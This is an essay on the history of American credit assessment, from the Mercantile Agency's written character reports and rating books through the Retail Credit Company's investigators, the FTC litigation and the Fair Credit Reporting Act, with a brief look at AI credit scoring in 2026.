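# How Institutions Replaced Judgments of Character with Statistical Scores, and What Changed

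## Judging character and computing a score

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. American lenders compute it from records of past borrowing, and most consult it before issuing a credit card, car loan or mortgage. For most of the country's history, lenders relied instead on what people who knew a borrower said or wrote about them. The merchant Lewis Tappan made this practice a business in 1841, when he founded the Mercantile Agency in New York to collect written reports on traders across the country. Fair, Isaac and Company, which opened in 1956, sold lenders formulas for scoring applicants, and its general-purpose FICO score reached the market in 1989, according to *The Long, Twisted History of Your Credit Score* (Trainor, 2015). Insurers, employers and parole boards have made similar shifts from judgments of character to scores, and some firms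 now use AI models that read text about a person and return a score.

Credit means handing over goods or money now against a promise to pay later, so the lender has to judge the person making the promise. This was easy among neighbours. Butchers and grocers carried their customers' bills from month to month, and hardly anyone lent to a true stranger, the historian Kenneth Lipartito (2011) writes in *The Narrative and the Algorithm*. But a city department store could have more customers than anyone could remember. Josh Lauer's *The Good Consumer* (2008) quotes a St. Louis credit manager of 1915 whose ledgers held 35,000 to 40,000 names. Lauer (2017) also describes a 74-year-old man who asked a clerk in a Cleveland store to charge his purchases in November 1913. The clerk did not know him and insisted on phoning the credit department, which confirmed his identity and his good credit. By 1936,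 local credit bureaus in more than 1,000 American cities held records on 60 million charge customers, according to TIME's *Credit Men*.

Some borrowers have reasons to stay unknown to lenders. Lipartito points out that a borrower gains by controlling what each lender knows, and that a risky borrower does best by hiding among good ones. In Kenya, where lenders now make small loans over mobile phones, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) report in *Risk, Data, Alignment* that some borrowers cope with their debts by changing SIM cards.

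Credit managers, who decided which customers of a store or wholesale house could pay later, judged applicants by the "three Cs" of character, capacity and capital. Capital was what the applicant owned. Capacity was experience, business sense and a record of earning. Character was a reputation for honesty and a willingness to pay, as distinct from the means to pay. Barry Popik's *Three C's of Credit (Credit reputation, capacity and collateral)* includes an example of the trio in this form from the Mercantile Agency's annual for 1871. A business textbook of 1911 added that "the greatest of these is character", and most lenders professed to agree. The banker J. P. Morgan told a congressional inquiry in 1912 that character came before money or property, and a manual for credit bureaus still put it first in 1951. Under this ranking, a wage earner with little property could get credit on a good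 name, while a store might turn away a rich gambler.

Character was hard to judge because nobody could see it directly. Lauer finds that by the 1920s credit writers distinguished reputation, or what others thought of a person, from character, or what the person really was, and managers looked for character in an applicant's speech, manner and gaze. In *Findings of Risk Factor Studies*, the economist David Durand (1941) complained that "moral risk", a competing term in the trade, had no standard meaning. Some lenders used it for personal integrity alone, while others included the ability to earn a living and handle money, which nearly makes capacity part of character.

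### Report, rating and score

A narrative report is a written account of a person's life, business and reputation, prepared for someone deciding whether to trust them. R. G. Dun, the firm that grew out of Tappan's agency, told its writers in a guide, "The report is a story." The writer put events in order and implied what had caused what, but gave no advice, leaving the creditor to draw the conclusion.

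A rating is a letter or number that encodes an assessor's opinion. Tappan's competitor John Bradstreet published a ratings book in 1857, and Lipartito compares its symbols to a telegraph code. A reader looked up a symbol in a key and found a phrase such as "slow payer". Department stores later used colours in a similar way. One in Worcester, Massachusetts, attached a red disc to the file card of a customer who could have no credit and a gold disc to the card of one who could owe $150 or more. Even if a credit manager had given each of the three Cs up to 33 points and added them, the total would still have been a rating, because the 33 would not have come from the store's record of bad debts.

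A statistical score comes from a fixed rule whose weights are estimated from the outcomes of past cases. Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gathered the information needed for such a rule by comparing good and bad loans to find which facts about the borrowers distinguished them. He also had figures on some two million loans that a large personal finance company made between 1934 and 1937. People who earned $51 to $100 a month took 16.1 per cent of those loans and accounted for 22.2 per cent of the ones the company wrote off, so their share of the losses was 1.4 times their share of the lending. For people who earned more than $200, the ratio was about 0.7. Income mattered, but less than lenders supposed. It scored only 9.6 on Durand's index of how far a trait separates bad loans from the rest, which runs from 0 for no difference to a maximum of 100.

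Durand urged caution about this result because lenders had already turned away the poorest applicants, and a lender learns outcomes only for the people it accepts. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and it affects every score built only from approved loans. Later scorecards combined many comparisons like his into one sum of points.

*Credit Scores* (2024) explains that conventional American scores predict only one event, a payment 90 or more days late within the next eight quarters. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 past borrowers with records much like a given applicant's fell that far behind. The applicant's score represents that 8 percent rate, and applicants with similar records get the same score whether or not they will go on to pay. The calculation counts a person who pays in full after 100 days as a failure and a dishonest person who pays on time as a success. A lender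 who treats the score as a measure of honesty is adding a judgment that the calculation does not include.

Lipartito writes that scoring predicts powerfully for populations but, unlike a narrative report, has no causal model of the individual. It also depends on the future resembling the past. Mwesigwa and colleagues draw on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure from past statistics, and uncertainty, which they cannot measure because it depends on events nobody anticipated. After nine months among lenders in Nairobi, they concluded that the two are hard to separate in practice, and that staff constantly had to negotiate what their models presented as risk.

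Offices also combine scoring with personal judgment. In the commercial lending that *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines, a scorecard produces a preliminary result, which a loan officer then adjusts to set the final risk rating. A number in a bank's file may therefore be a score or an officer's adjustment of one, and an outsider cannot tell which from the number alone.

### One applicant, three refusals

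Fairness, accountability and contestability are useful criteria for comparing these methods. Fairness means that like cases are treated alike, and that no group is treated worse or subjected to more errors without justification. Statisticians have written several formal definitions of fairness, and these can conflict. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and may be penalized for a bad one. Contestability means that the person judged can learn the reasons for a decision, challenge them and get the decision changed.

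Ellen Marsh, an invented applicant, is an unmarried office clerk of 26 who rents a room. She once paid a furniture dealer four months late because she was ill. She applies for a credit account at a department store in 1925, 1975 and 2026, and the store refuses her each time.

In 1925, a credit manager chats with the applicant about her job, her family and her rent. He may wait until she leaves to take notes, as New York's leading credit men did. Then he telephones the credit bureau and hears about her furniture debt. The bureau's card probably has a space headed "Remarks", where a clerk could record her excuse by writing "been sick". If she had paid his store late, he could show her its ledger card. But the debt was to another merchant, so he cannot tell her who complained, and he may not know, because bureaus disguised their sources in code. He can only send her to the bureau.

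A woman who is refused credit by a store's credit manager knows who refused her, and he can change his mind on the spot. Stores did make private agreements with customers. Wanamaker's in Philadelphia, for example, used the code "U" for customers with whom it had reached an "understanding". But she has no federal statute to hold him to, and fairness is the weakest part of this system. One credit manager thought it "asinine" to question a lady of social standing and a stenographer in the same way, and another credit writer claimed that young unmarried women in offices had "decided tendencies to live beyond their means".

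By November 1975, a clerk adds up points for her occupation, her housing, her time at one address and her payment record. The total falls below the store's cut-off. Anyone else with the same answers gets the same total, which is fairer than the interview, but the points table has no entry for illness. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the store must tell her if a credit bureau's report played any part in the refusal, and must give her the bureau's name and address. U.S. Code's *Credit Reporting Agencies* contains the wording then in force. She can see her file at the bureau and have mistakes corrected. However, the record of her late payment is accurate, and the provision doesn't entitle her to see the points table.

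She has one other protection, which is a few weeks old. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect on 28 October 1975 and made it unlawful to treat credit applicants worse because of sex or marital status, though Koon (1977) notes that many provisions had later starting dates, running through 1976. If the table deducts points for being a single woman, Marsh has a good case but almost no way of finding out. The store is legally responsible, but the clerk cannot change her total, and the people who chose the weights will never meet her.

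In 2026 an AI model reads her application, her bureau file and perhaps her bank statements, and returns a score with a short explanation. She is now entitled to more information than in either earlier year. If the refusal rests even partly on a consumer report, the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires the store to notify her, disclose any numerical credit score it used and give her the bureau's contact details. The current Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles her to specific reasons. If the documents include a note about her illness, the model can take it into account, as the credit manager could in 1925.

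The explanation is the weak point, because a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, will write a fluent paragraph about why it gave Marsh a low score, and neither she nor the store can easily check whether that paragraph describes what produced the score. Using a machine doesn't rule out unequal treatment either, since a model with enough data can pick up stand-ins for sex, race or religion, a danger that Mwesigwa and colleagues cite from earlier research. They also cite work arguing that automation moves human discretion elsewhere without removing it. Here, that discretion has passed to the people who chose the data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, who may work at three different companies. Marsh can dispute an error in her file, but if the facts in it are accurate, the notice rules don't oblige the store to reconsider.

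### Two accounts of the change

People who build scores usually describe this history as progress from prejudice to evidence. According to *Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016), analysts first relied on their own judgment, and statistical methods then proved more objective and let lenders automate decisions and make more loans at lower cost. Economists add that better information allows lenders to charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. The account has solid support. Trainor describes how early credit reports reflected the racial, class and gender biases of mostly white, male reporters. By 1970 Congress was hearing complaints that innuendo and irrelevant details of private life led lenders to deny people credit, and payment records seemed to offer a remedy. Whether formulas predict better than people is a separate question,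 which parole researchers began to test in the 1920s.

Lipartito and Lauer doubt that lending moved in only one direction, from judging character to computing scores. Lipartito argues that people produce information under pressure from law and competition, and that every method of assessment rests on a convention about what counts as valid evidence. Conventions can fail. After the financial crisis of 2008, he reports, a lender asked a couple with high FICO scores to write a "motivational letter" explaining why they wanted a house and whether they planned to have children. Lauer argues that financial identity is a moral identity. He told Perspectives on History (2017), the American Historical Association's magazine, that consumer data now comes "coded in 'objective' numbers that neutralize the explicit tone of moralizing". Some evidence supports this. Durand found income a weak guide and conjectured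 that defaults owed more to lack of character and poor handling of money than to low earnings. A 2008 version of the three Cs in Barry Popik's collection replaces character with "credit score". Lipartito does not go quite as far as Lauer, since he thinks the FICO score contradicted the idea that credit should reflect moral character, even though it steered lenders much as the old narratives had.

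The two accounts are compatible in many respects, because a score can predict well and still carry a moral label, but they disagree about why the change happened. If better technique had been enough, business lending should have changed as consumer lending did, and for a long time it did not. Dun & Bradstreet, formed by the merger of the two old agencies, built a predictive score in 1974, yet in 2001 it still conducted some 4 million interviews a year, compared with 94,000 cases of shared trade data. Lipartito's explanation is that wholesalers kept what they knew about their customers from competitors, while department stores, and later the banks that issued credit cards, found ways to pool such information.

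## The Mercantile Agency's written reports on merchants, 1841 to the 1940s

Country storekeepers of the 1830s came to New York each spring and fall to buy stock on credit, and wholesalers had to decide whether to trust men whose shops they had never seen. Many relied on letters of recommendation. The silk merchants Lewis and Arthur Tappan advertised credit to anyone with "respectable letters", and Lauer finds that they lost heavily because a determined stranger could usually get one. Some letter-writers also secretly contradicted their own recommendations. *The Untold History of Transparency* (Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, 2014) quotes an 1861 essay about a man who wrote a warm recommendation and then mailed a private note warning the recipient against its bearer.

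The financial panic of 1837 nearly bankrupted the Tappans, and in 1841 Lewis Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency to sell wholesalers reports on merchants that would be more useful than letters of recommendation. He gave up his stake in 1854. Robert Graham Dun took over in 1859, and the firm traded as R. G. Dun & Co. until it merged with its chief rival, the Bradstreet Company, in 1933.

Tappan offered doubters a free trial, according to Bunk's *Rate the Room*. A merchant could bring in a list of the bad debts he had made since the agency opened and see how each debtor had stood in its books at the time of the sale. This checked the reports against what happened later, as statisticians do when they test a score. Because the list included only bad debts, the trial could show how many bad payers the agency had spotted, but not how many good payers it had wrongly marked down.

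### One report, from the county town to the counter

A report on a storekeeper in Ohio, for example, began with a lawyer in his county town. Tappan first recruited correspondents among his fellow opponents of slavery and turned to local lawyers when he ran out, according to Financial History (2017). Abraham Lincoln was one of the lawyers. The agency had more than 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s, and for decades it paid most of them nothing. In return for their reports, it referred local debt collection work to them, and they hoped to live off the fees.

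The lawyer wrote down what he knew or had heard about the storekeeper's property, habits and standing among his neighbours. Until at least the 1860s, he seldom relied on public records or the storekeeper's own accounts. He worked in secret. One correspondent asked the agency for printed envelopes because he feared the post office would recognise his handwriting.

In New York a clerk condensed the letter and copied it into a ledger. He entered the date and replaced the lawyer's name with a code number or initials. A visitor in 1851 found more than thirty men working in the office and more than 100 volumes of 600 or 700 pages each. Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports* puts the surviving collection at 2,522 volumes.

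When the storekeeper ordered goods, the wholesaler sent a trusted clerk to the agency with a subscriber's ticket. An agency clerk behind a screened counter read the storekeeper's entry aloud. The visitor could not have a copy, but he could take notes unless the agency thought the contents too inflammatory. If fresh news arrived later, the agency sent the wholesaler a slip inviting him to visit.

The arrangement's weak point was how it paid the lawyers who served as correspondents. Lipartito notes that a correspondent stood to gain when a local business failed, because the agency would then send him the business's debts to collect. A Missouri case against Bradstreet, which used correspondents in the same way, shows the harm this could do. In 1890 the Minter brothers, merchants in Sedalia, passed over William Parmerlee, a lawyer they had employed before. Parmerlee told another lawyer that he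 would have them "under the ground in 90 days" and that there would be claims to collect. He was also Bradstreet's correspondent in Sedalia, and he began to send in bad reports on the brothers, which alarmed their creditors. The brothers gave Bradstreet's managers in New York full accounts of their business, but the rumours kept returning, and the courts did not settle the matter in their favour until 1903.

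Probably few correspondents were so brazen, but all of them had the same incentive. Even Peter Earling, a credit manager who approved of the agencies, complained in 1890 of "personal favoritism or prejudice" in the reports that unpaid lawyers wrote. Dun had begun hiring full-time reporters in the 1860s, partly to check on correspondents whose accounts did not add up.

### What the correspondents wrote

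The clerks abbreviated heavily. With the abbreviations spelled out, an entry from April 1852 says that Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, had been in business for ten years, calls him "a hard scrubbing, industrious, money making man", and ends by saying that he owned real estate and had no debts. A careful creditor could have checked the real estate but not the "hard scrubbing", which mattered more to him because it explained how Hutchins had acquired the property and suggested that he would acquire more.

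Hutchins failed several times before he went out of business in 1860. The correspondents still wrote about him with some sympathy because he tried to repay his creditors, an effort that a modern score would not reflect.

In March 1850, a correspondent who had known the Philadelphia paper dealer Charles Dull for ten years wrote that he "enjoys generally a poor reputation as a man". But Dull owned good property, and "if he gives his note he will no doubt pay it" (a note being a written promise to pay). Lauer asks what a creditor in a distant city could make of this. One answer is that the correspondent had separated whether people liked Dull from whether he paid, which credit men usually combined under "character". A reader who wanted a one-word description of Dull would have had to choose between the two.

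Alfred Herrenschmidt, the son of a wealthy French leather dealer, got the most confident of the three reports when he set up in New York in 1852. "There is no reason why he should not succeed", the correspondent wrote. Two years later his business had closed, and people said he had fled to Strasbourg. Lauer judges that the agency could fairly easily identify the best and worst traders but had trouble with the large group in between. That seems plausible, though it rests on chosen examples, not a count.

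The reports covered merchants' religion, politics and marriages as well as their debts and real estate. In 1856 the New York Times printed one that described Peter Mullen, an Illinois trader, as recently married to his second wife and "professionally a Methodist". Another newspaper's version added that he was a Whig. Being described as a Methodist did not hurt a merchant whose correspondent was also a Methodist. In country towns, where merchants often split along religious or party lines, they commonly accused the local correspondent of favouring his own side.

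Outsiders had more to fear from this. *That Mysterious People*, the historian Rowena Olegario's 1999 article on Jewish merchants, is about transparency. An agency wanted a trader's affairs open to strangers, and merchants who borrowed mainly within their own community had less to show. Black and women traders faced the prejudices that Trainor describes. But the agency did record their businesses, so a distant wholesaler could learn that they existed. Harvard Library recommends the ledgers for research on women and African American business owners because traditional business sources neglect them. The survival of these entries does not establish how often traders were denied credit because of a correspondent's opinion of their race or sex.

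### Libel law and secrecy

A trader could sue for libel over a false written statement that damaged their credit. The agencies defended themselves with a doctrine called qualified privilege. It protects someone who has a duty to pass on information and does so in good faith to a person with a real interest in it, as when an employer writes a frank reference. If the doctrine applied, the trader could not win damages for an honest mistake and had to prove malice.

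The engraver Waterman Ormsby sued the agency in 1854 for reporting that he was a counterfeiter and had left his wife for a prostitute. He lost because the agency had acted without deliberate malice and had told only a subscriber, in strict confidence. The agency therefore needed secrecy at its counter for legal protection, as well as to keep its reports from people who had not paid.

Madison (1974), in *The Evolution of Commercial Credit Reporting Agencies in Nineteenth-Century America*, notes that the courts did not extend this privilege to printed reference books. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage traced 28 libel cases between 1851 and 1916 and could identify the type of publication in 18 of them. Judges accepted the privilege in nine of the eleven cases about confidential reports and in none of the seven about printed books or update sheets. The supreme courts of Georgia and Idaho rejected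 it in the other two cases about confidential reports. The Idaho judge wrote in 1914 that a company selling reports about others "must be sure that it is peddling the truth".

The doctrine did not itself forbid the agency to show a merchant his own entry, but Dun had its own reasons to refuse. A merchant who never learned what his entry said had little to sue over, and a copy might have helped him guess which neighbour had written it. In the first big libel suit, which John and Horace Beardsley of Norwalk, Ohio, brought in 1851, Tappan's successor Benjamin Douglass spent twenty days in jail for refusing to name his correspondents there.

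Subscribers had little recourse either. Dun always maintained that it did not guarantee its reports, and it won when a client sued over money lost on a loan. The agency was therefore usually not held liable when its false or careless reports harmed traders or lenders.

### How merchants fought back

The Beardsleys complained of a report that John's wife was about to seek a divorce and alimony, which would reduce his real estate holdings and ruin the partners. The first verdict awarded them $10,000, at a time when the Mercantile Agency made about $40,000 a year. The US Supreme Court reversed it in 1870 on a technicality.

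Historians have usually attributed the agencies' survival to demand for their reports and the growing tolerance of judges. Madison thinks they lasted mainly because they met new business needs. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage accept that creditors wanted the reports, but after reading Dun's legal correspondence they reject the idea that judges became more tolerant. Samuel Wagner, Dun's chief lawyer, advised his colleagues to use every possible step to "strangle" one case before trial. Of 43 American disputes with a known outcome, most from the 1880s and 1890s, courts dismissed 14 on a technicality, plaintiffs dropped 13, and Dun settled 12 for an average of $250. Only four reached judgment, and Dun lost two.

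Dun used harsh methods against libel suits. A plaintiff needed witnesses who had seen the libel, nearly always subscribers, and Wagner proposed telling them that testifying would break their contract with Dun and make them publishers of the libel themselves. When Emma Patterson sued in New Jersey, her witnesses said that someone from Dun had threatened to take away the rating of a firm whose partner was due to testify. The surviving letters are a haphazard collection, so the proportions are only a rough guide. But much of this evidence comes from Dun's own managers and lawyers, who had no reason to make the firm look worse than it was.

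Merchants did no better with legislators. In 1874 the legislatures of Missouri, Pennsylvania, Illinois and New York considered the agencies' conduct, and one Pennsylvania bill would have punished them for false representations. Dun's managers organised business opinion against it. Madison found only one state regulation that hurt an agency in the last quarter of the century, which South Dakota introduced in 1891.

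Well-connected traders could do better by influencing the agency's reports than by suing. *Clarke has obtained Reports*, Amanda Mushal's study of the South Carolina ledgers, finds that businessmen and businesswomen learned what the agency had on them through relatives and through creditors who subscribed to it. Some went to the Charleston branch in person to give their side. *Allow Me to Suggest that your Inquiry Is a Funk* follows Edward Bancroft, a Charleston dry-goods merchant and bank director who made himself a trusted source for Dun's correspondents. He used that position to improve the reputations of his family, his associates and the businesses he had invested in. In a few extreme cases, merchants arranged sham inquiries from wholesalers to make a trader whom nobody trusted appear to be in demand.

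Only people with the right friends could contest a report this way. It also made the ledgers less reliable for everyone else, because a subscriber who heard a good report on a Bancroft business could not know that Bancroft had supplied it.

### The rating books

Sending a clerk across town for every order took time, so Bradstreet first tried a printed sheet with a numerical key. The string "1 6 8 11 14 17 21 25" after a dealer's name meant that the dealer was, among other things, making money, economical, of good moral character and not sued. His 1857 book covered about 17,000 traders in nine cities and reduced each to a summary mark.

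Dun held back, because a printed book invited libel suits and put valuable information into the hands of anyone who could borrow it. But Bradstreet's book was taking its customers. In 1859 Dun brought out its own, with more than 20,000 names, bound in heavy leather and fitted with a lock. The edition of 1864 gave each trader two marks. One was for "pecuniary strength", meaning estimated capital, on this scale:

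| Mark | Estimated capital |
|---|---|
| A1+ | $1 million or more |
| A1 | $500,000 to $1 million |
| 1 | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| 1½ | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| 2½ | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| 3½ | $5,000 to $10,000 |

The other mark, for "general credit", ran from A1 ("unlimited") down to 3½ ("fair"). A shop marked 3 for capital and 3½ for general credit had between $10,000 and $25,000 in capital and, in the agency's opinion, fair credit.

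Suppose the owner of this shop has paid every bill on time for twenty years. The general credit mark was supposed to reflect his character and ability, so his record might earn him an A1. But A1 meant "unlimited", and no sensible wholesaler would ship unlimited goods to a shop with $15,000. As Lipartito explains, the agency could not give a small retailer the same grade as a giant merchant such as Marshall Field, but any lower grade misled readers about the retailer's willingness to pay. Robert Dun gave priority to capital, telling his New York office to make "a constant effort" to keep the credit mark close to the capital mark.

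Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage examined the roughly 140 entries under the letter C for Columbus, Ohio, in Dun's July 1886 reference book, which by then graded credit as High, Good, Fair or Limited. About 10 per cent of the entries had High and 53 per cent Good. Another 12 per cent had Limited, all of them in the lowest brackets for capital. They interpret this as legal caution, since a shop with tiny capital could not easily sue over "limited" credit. For the same reason, Dun's printed update sheets avoided bad news and told subscribers to "call at office", which readers soon took to mean "bad".

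The honest small shopkeeper was at a disadvantage once the agency turned its opinion into a mark, because a correspondent could write that he was poor and always paid, but the mark in the book could not show both. Dun urged subscribers to come in for the full report, but those who had bought only the book could not.

The number of names grew anyway, from 350,000 in 1868 to a million in 1886, though nobody had shown that the marks predicted well. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage cite a 2010 working paper in which Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen compared Dun's ratings for 1875 to 1877 with business failures up to 1884 and judged the ratings "unreliable and variably useful predictors". Because the ratings were abbreviated opinions, this result doesn't show how well a formula fitted to past failures would have predicted. The episode suggests that buyers will accept a quick mark without proof that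 it works, and that competition can force a reluctant firm to supply one.

### Why the written report survived

Professional credit managers wanted firmer information. They founded the National Association of Credit Men in 1896 and soon complained about the agencies' guesswork. Their 1900 survey found that nearly 60 per cent of the reports they received from the Dun and Bradstreet agencies contained no financial statement or were more than a year old. They proposed that competing firms share their ledgers, which recorded how promptly each customer had paid. *Birth of the Credit Man, 1890-1920*, a paper on the association, notes that such exchanges were established in Britain and Germany but developed more slowly in the United States.

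Wholesalers would not expose their best customers to rivals by sharing ledgers. In 1909 Dun said that many lenders refused to say anything about their customers, and called this a serious handicap "that seems to be growing". In 1920 sellers still relied on the agencies rather than shared ledgers for 70 per cent of orders.

Dun profited from this reluctance by gathering facts from all sides and issuing only finished reports, so that no reader could tell whose ledger a fact had come from. It also priced the rating books so that they would not undercut the reports. Typewriters and carbon paper made reports cheaper to copy, and reporters learned to write them better. The reports still involved moral judgment, since a 1918 manual told reporters that many years of steady success were evidence of "the standard virtues". The 1944 handbook still called for a story that built to a climax. According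 to the handbook, there had been "no fundamental change" in agency reporting for fifty years because creditors' attitude to debtors had not changed.

Lipartito puts more weight on the hoarding of payment records, which is the better explanation but not a complete one. Businesses differed far more from one another than wage earners did, and many kept poor accounts or none, so a formula might have done badly even with shared data. But by 1954 Dun & Bradstreet was selling a limited form of credit scoring in women's apparel and dry goods, where buyers needed quick answers, which suggests that scoring was workable in at least some trades. For scores to replace judgment on merit, someone first had to be able to show that they were better. That required a record of who paid and who did not across many lenders, which the wholesale trade never assembled.

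Payment records remained scarce after the handbook's time. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, filed a complaint about products that Dun & Bradstreet had sold since at least 2015. It alleged that small firms had bought them to add their good payment history to their reports, and that the company had rejected most of what they submitted.

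## The Retail Credit Company and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970

Retail stores, unlike wholesalers, assembled shared payment records. A store that sold on account kept a ledger of when each customer paid, and by reporting to a local credit bureau it could learn how a new applicant had paid elsewhere. Lauer finds no organisation devoted to consumer credit reporting before 1870. Stores had little other information about applicants. By the early twentieth century a wholesaler could require a merchant to sign a financial statement, but a department store could not ask the same of a customer buying a coat. Retail credit managers founded a national association in 1912, and by 1940 the local bureaus formed a national network. Landlords, employers, tax assessors and the police also used the files.

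A ledger entry was better evidence than a country lawyer's letter in that it stated what a customer had done about a particular bill, so a bureau could check it against the store's books.

The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta sold insurers information they needed but no store recorded, such as whether an applicant for car insurance drank. The brothers Cator and Guy Woolford founded it in 1898, and Cator had started out as a grocer in Chattanooga, according to the company profile *Equifax, Inc*. Its investigators called on neighbours and acquaintances and asked about an applicant's drinking, marriage and housekeeping. This was close to the Mercantile Agency's old method, except that the company used salaried investigators instead of unpaid lawyers and reported on ordinary households instead of shops.

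By 1974 the company had about 4,600 of these investigators and 17,000 customers, and it produced more than 20 million reports a year. These figures appear in *Equifax Inc., a Corporation, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1982), an 11th Circuit appeals court ruling on the company's methods. The investigators also looked for risks that were not moral failings. Scuba diving could count against someone applying for life insurance, and a teenage driver in the family could count against someone insuring a car. The company renamed itself Equifax in 1976 and is now one of the three national credit bureaus.

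### Congress and the files, 1966 to 1970

Congress came across private credit files while investigating a proposed federal database. In 1966 a committee held hearings on the database, which would have let agencies such as the Census Bureau and the tax authorities share statistics. Members denounced the plan as state surveillance, and the government dropped it. Lauer argues in *Database Panic* that the more startling discovery was that credit bureaus already had much of the public under surveillance. In May 1968 a House subcommittee on invasion of privacy held a hearing on the Retail Credit Company, recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' 88-page *Retail Credit Co. of Atlanta, Ga* (1968). The next year a House bill, *H. R. 6071* (1969), proposed to protect consumers against "arbitrary, erroneous, and malicious credit information".

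Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the Senate bill, was most worried about mistakes. In a speech that the FTC (1980) later quoted in a ruling against Equifax, he admitted that nobody had made a definitive study of how accurate the files were. But even if they were 99 per cent accurate, which he doubted, errors in the other 1 per cent would affect more than a million people. Representative Clement Zablocki, who helped write the House bill, added that a person could lose a job, an insurance policy or a mortgage because of one error. Congress therefore legislated without a measured error rate, and the FTC did not produce one for more than forty years.

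### What the 1970 Act required

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to any "consumer report", which it defines as a written or oral communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit or on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". Someone must also use the information, or expect to use it, in deciding on personal credit, insurance, a job or a similar matter. An agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers for others, whether for fees or as a non-profit cooperative. The Act therefore covered both Retail Credit and the bureaus that merchants owned jointly, but not a store describing its own dealings with a customer. These definitions are still in force, and job applicants now rely on them in lawsuits over AI hiring scores.

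The Act allowed an agency to supply a report only for certain purposes. The agency could do so under a court order, with the consumer's written authorisation, or for a decision on credit, insurance, employment or a government licence that depended on the applicant's finances. It could also supply a report to a buyer with any other "legitimate business need" in a transaction with the consumer, which left a good deal to the agency's judgment.

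The notice after an adverse action, which Ellen Marsh would have received in 1975, told a person which agency to contact. People could also ask an agency about their files without having been refused anything. The agency had to disclose the "nature and substance" of the file and, with some limits, who had received reports from it. It also had to name its sources, except for people whom investigators had interviewed about someone's character or way of life. Those names were disclosed only if the subject of the file sued, so a neighbour who called someone a drunk could otherwise stay anonymous, as Tappan's correspondents had.

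If the person disputed an item, the agency had to reinvestigate within a reasonable time, unless it had grounds to think the dispute frivolous. It had to delete anything it found to be wrong or could no longer verify. This was a large change from the libel suits of the previous century, in which a trader had to prove malice to overcome the agency's privilege. If the dispute remained unresolved, the person could file a short statement, and the agency had to include it or a summary in later reports. The person could also have the agency notify earlier recipients of a correction.

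Agencies had to remove most adverse items from their reports after seven years, even if the items were accurate, so Marsh's late payment to the furniture dealer would eventually have disappeared. They also had to update what neighbours had told them before using it in another report.

The Act required agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", but did not make them liable for every mistake. People could sue for damages if an agency broke the Act. In return, the Act barred most libel, privacy and negligence suits over what agencies disclosed under it, unless the person could show malice or a wilful intent to injure. It thus preserved something close to the old qualified privilege. The FTC could enforce the Act against agencies but could not write rules under it, because Congress rejected proposals to give it that power in 1970 and again in later attempts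 to amend the law.

The Act did not forbid reports on character. Lauer told Marketplace in *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that credit bureaus dropped impressions, such as how responsible a person seemed, for a more practical reason. They moved their records onto computers in the 1960s and 1970s, when memory was scarce, so they kept only facts such as the number of credit cards a person held. Retail Credit's insurance reports still depended on such impressions.

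### Retail Credit's investigators on trial

The fullest testimony on how the company's investigators worked came from a case the FTC brought against it in 1974. An administrative law judge, who tries cases within the agency, heard 317 witnesses, 221 of them current or former company employees.

Each investigator's reports had to bring in enough revenue to cover his salary and expenses and leave a margin for the company. The FTC (1980) published figures for one class of offices in 1973, where the average salary was $610 a month and the company allowed investigators about 50 cents of each dollar of revenue. An investigator there had to bring in about $1,200 a month before expenses. At about $5 for a life insurance report, that is roughly 240 reports a month, or eleven every working day.

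Branch managers chose which investigators the company timed, and one picked people from units with light workloads. The resulting figure of about 30 minutes for a basic life or car report makes the target look possible. The judge found that many investigators finished within a normal week and earned bonuses, but a substantial number could not. Some of those who could not finish listed sources they had never interviewed, and one admitted doing so about 75 per cent of the time. The company told its staff that "there is no room for prejudice in our work" and generally dismissed people it caught faking, but the judge found its supervision ineffective.

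Investigators also faced pressure to find unfavorable information. Head office audited samples of reports and counted the "declinable" information, which might lead an insurer to refuse someone, and the "protective" information, which might lead it to charge more. It then ranked the branches into thirds, and the results affected managers' bonuses. One manager announced that nobody in a unit would get a raise until every member had met the declinable target.

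According to the FTC, the pressure also affected the wording of reports. One branch manager told staff to leave out phrases such as "it is believed". A regional vice president complained that investigators weakened their findings by adding that an arrest for drunk driving was the only one known, or that the person had given up drinking three months earlier. A former investigator testified to making an "excessive" drinker appear to drink a little more than he did, and to inventing a number when neighbours could not say how often they had seen him drink. The company stopped auditing for adverse information in 1976.

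In December 1980 the FTC ruled that these incentives violated the accuracy duty, although nobody had produced an adverse report falsified by an investigator. Equifax appealed this finding but not the five others, and in 1982 the 11th Circuit set it aside. The judges reasoned that the incentives could hardly pose an unreasonable risk of error when a national investigation lasting over two years had found no real evidence of false adverse reports. The inaccuracies it did find favoured the consumer, if anyone.

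The investigators' habits may explain why. The trial judge found that they generally did not fake sources when they had discovered something unfavourable. Faking an interview saved time only if the investigator reported no problems, so the workload mostly led to falsely favourable reports, which hurt insurers more than applicants.

The bonus system posed a different danger, and the court's test was poorly suited to it. A report that omits "it is believed", or the drinker's three sober months, may contain no false statement for an investigation to find. The person described could not easily notice the omission either, because the Act entitled him to learn the substance of his file but not to receive a copy. The FTC understood this problem better than the court did, but after 317 witnesses it had very little direct evidence that applicants had been harmed.

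### What Congress added later

The missing right to a copy became a state issue too. A bill in the Alaska Legislature (1976) dealt with giving people copies of their reports. The man who addressed legislators for the state's retailers also spoke for Equifax and for the Anchorage businessmen who owned the city's credit bureau. Federal law caught up in stages:

| | Act of 1970 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
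| What people may see | "Nature and substance" of the file | Everything in the file (1996); a free yearly copy from each national bureau (2003) |
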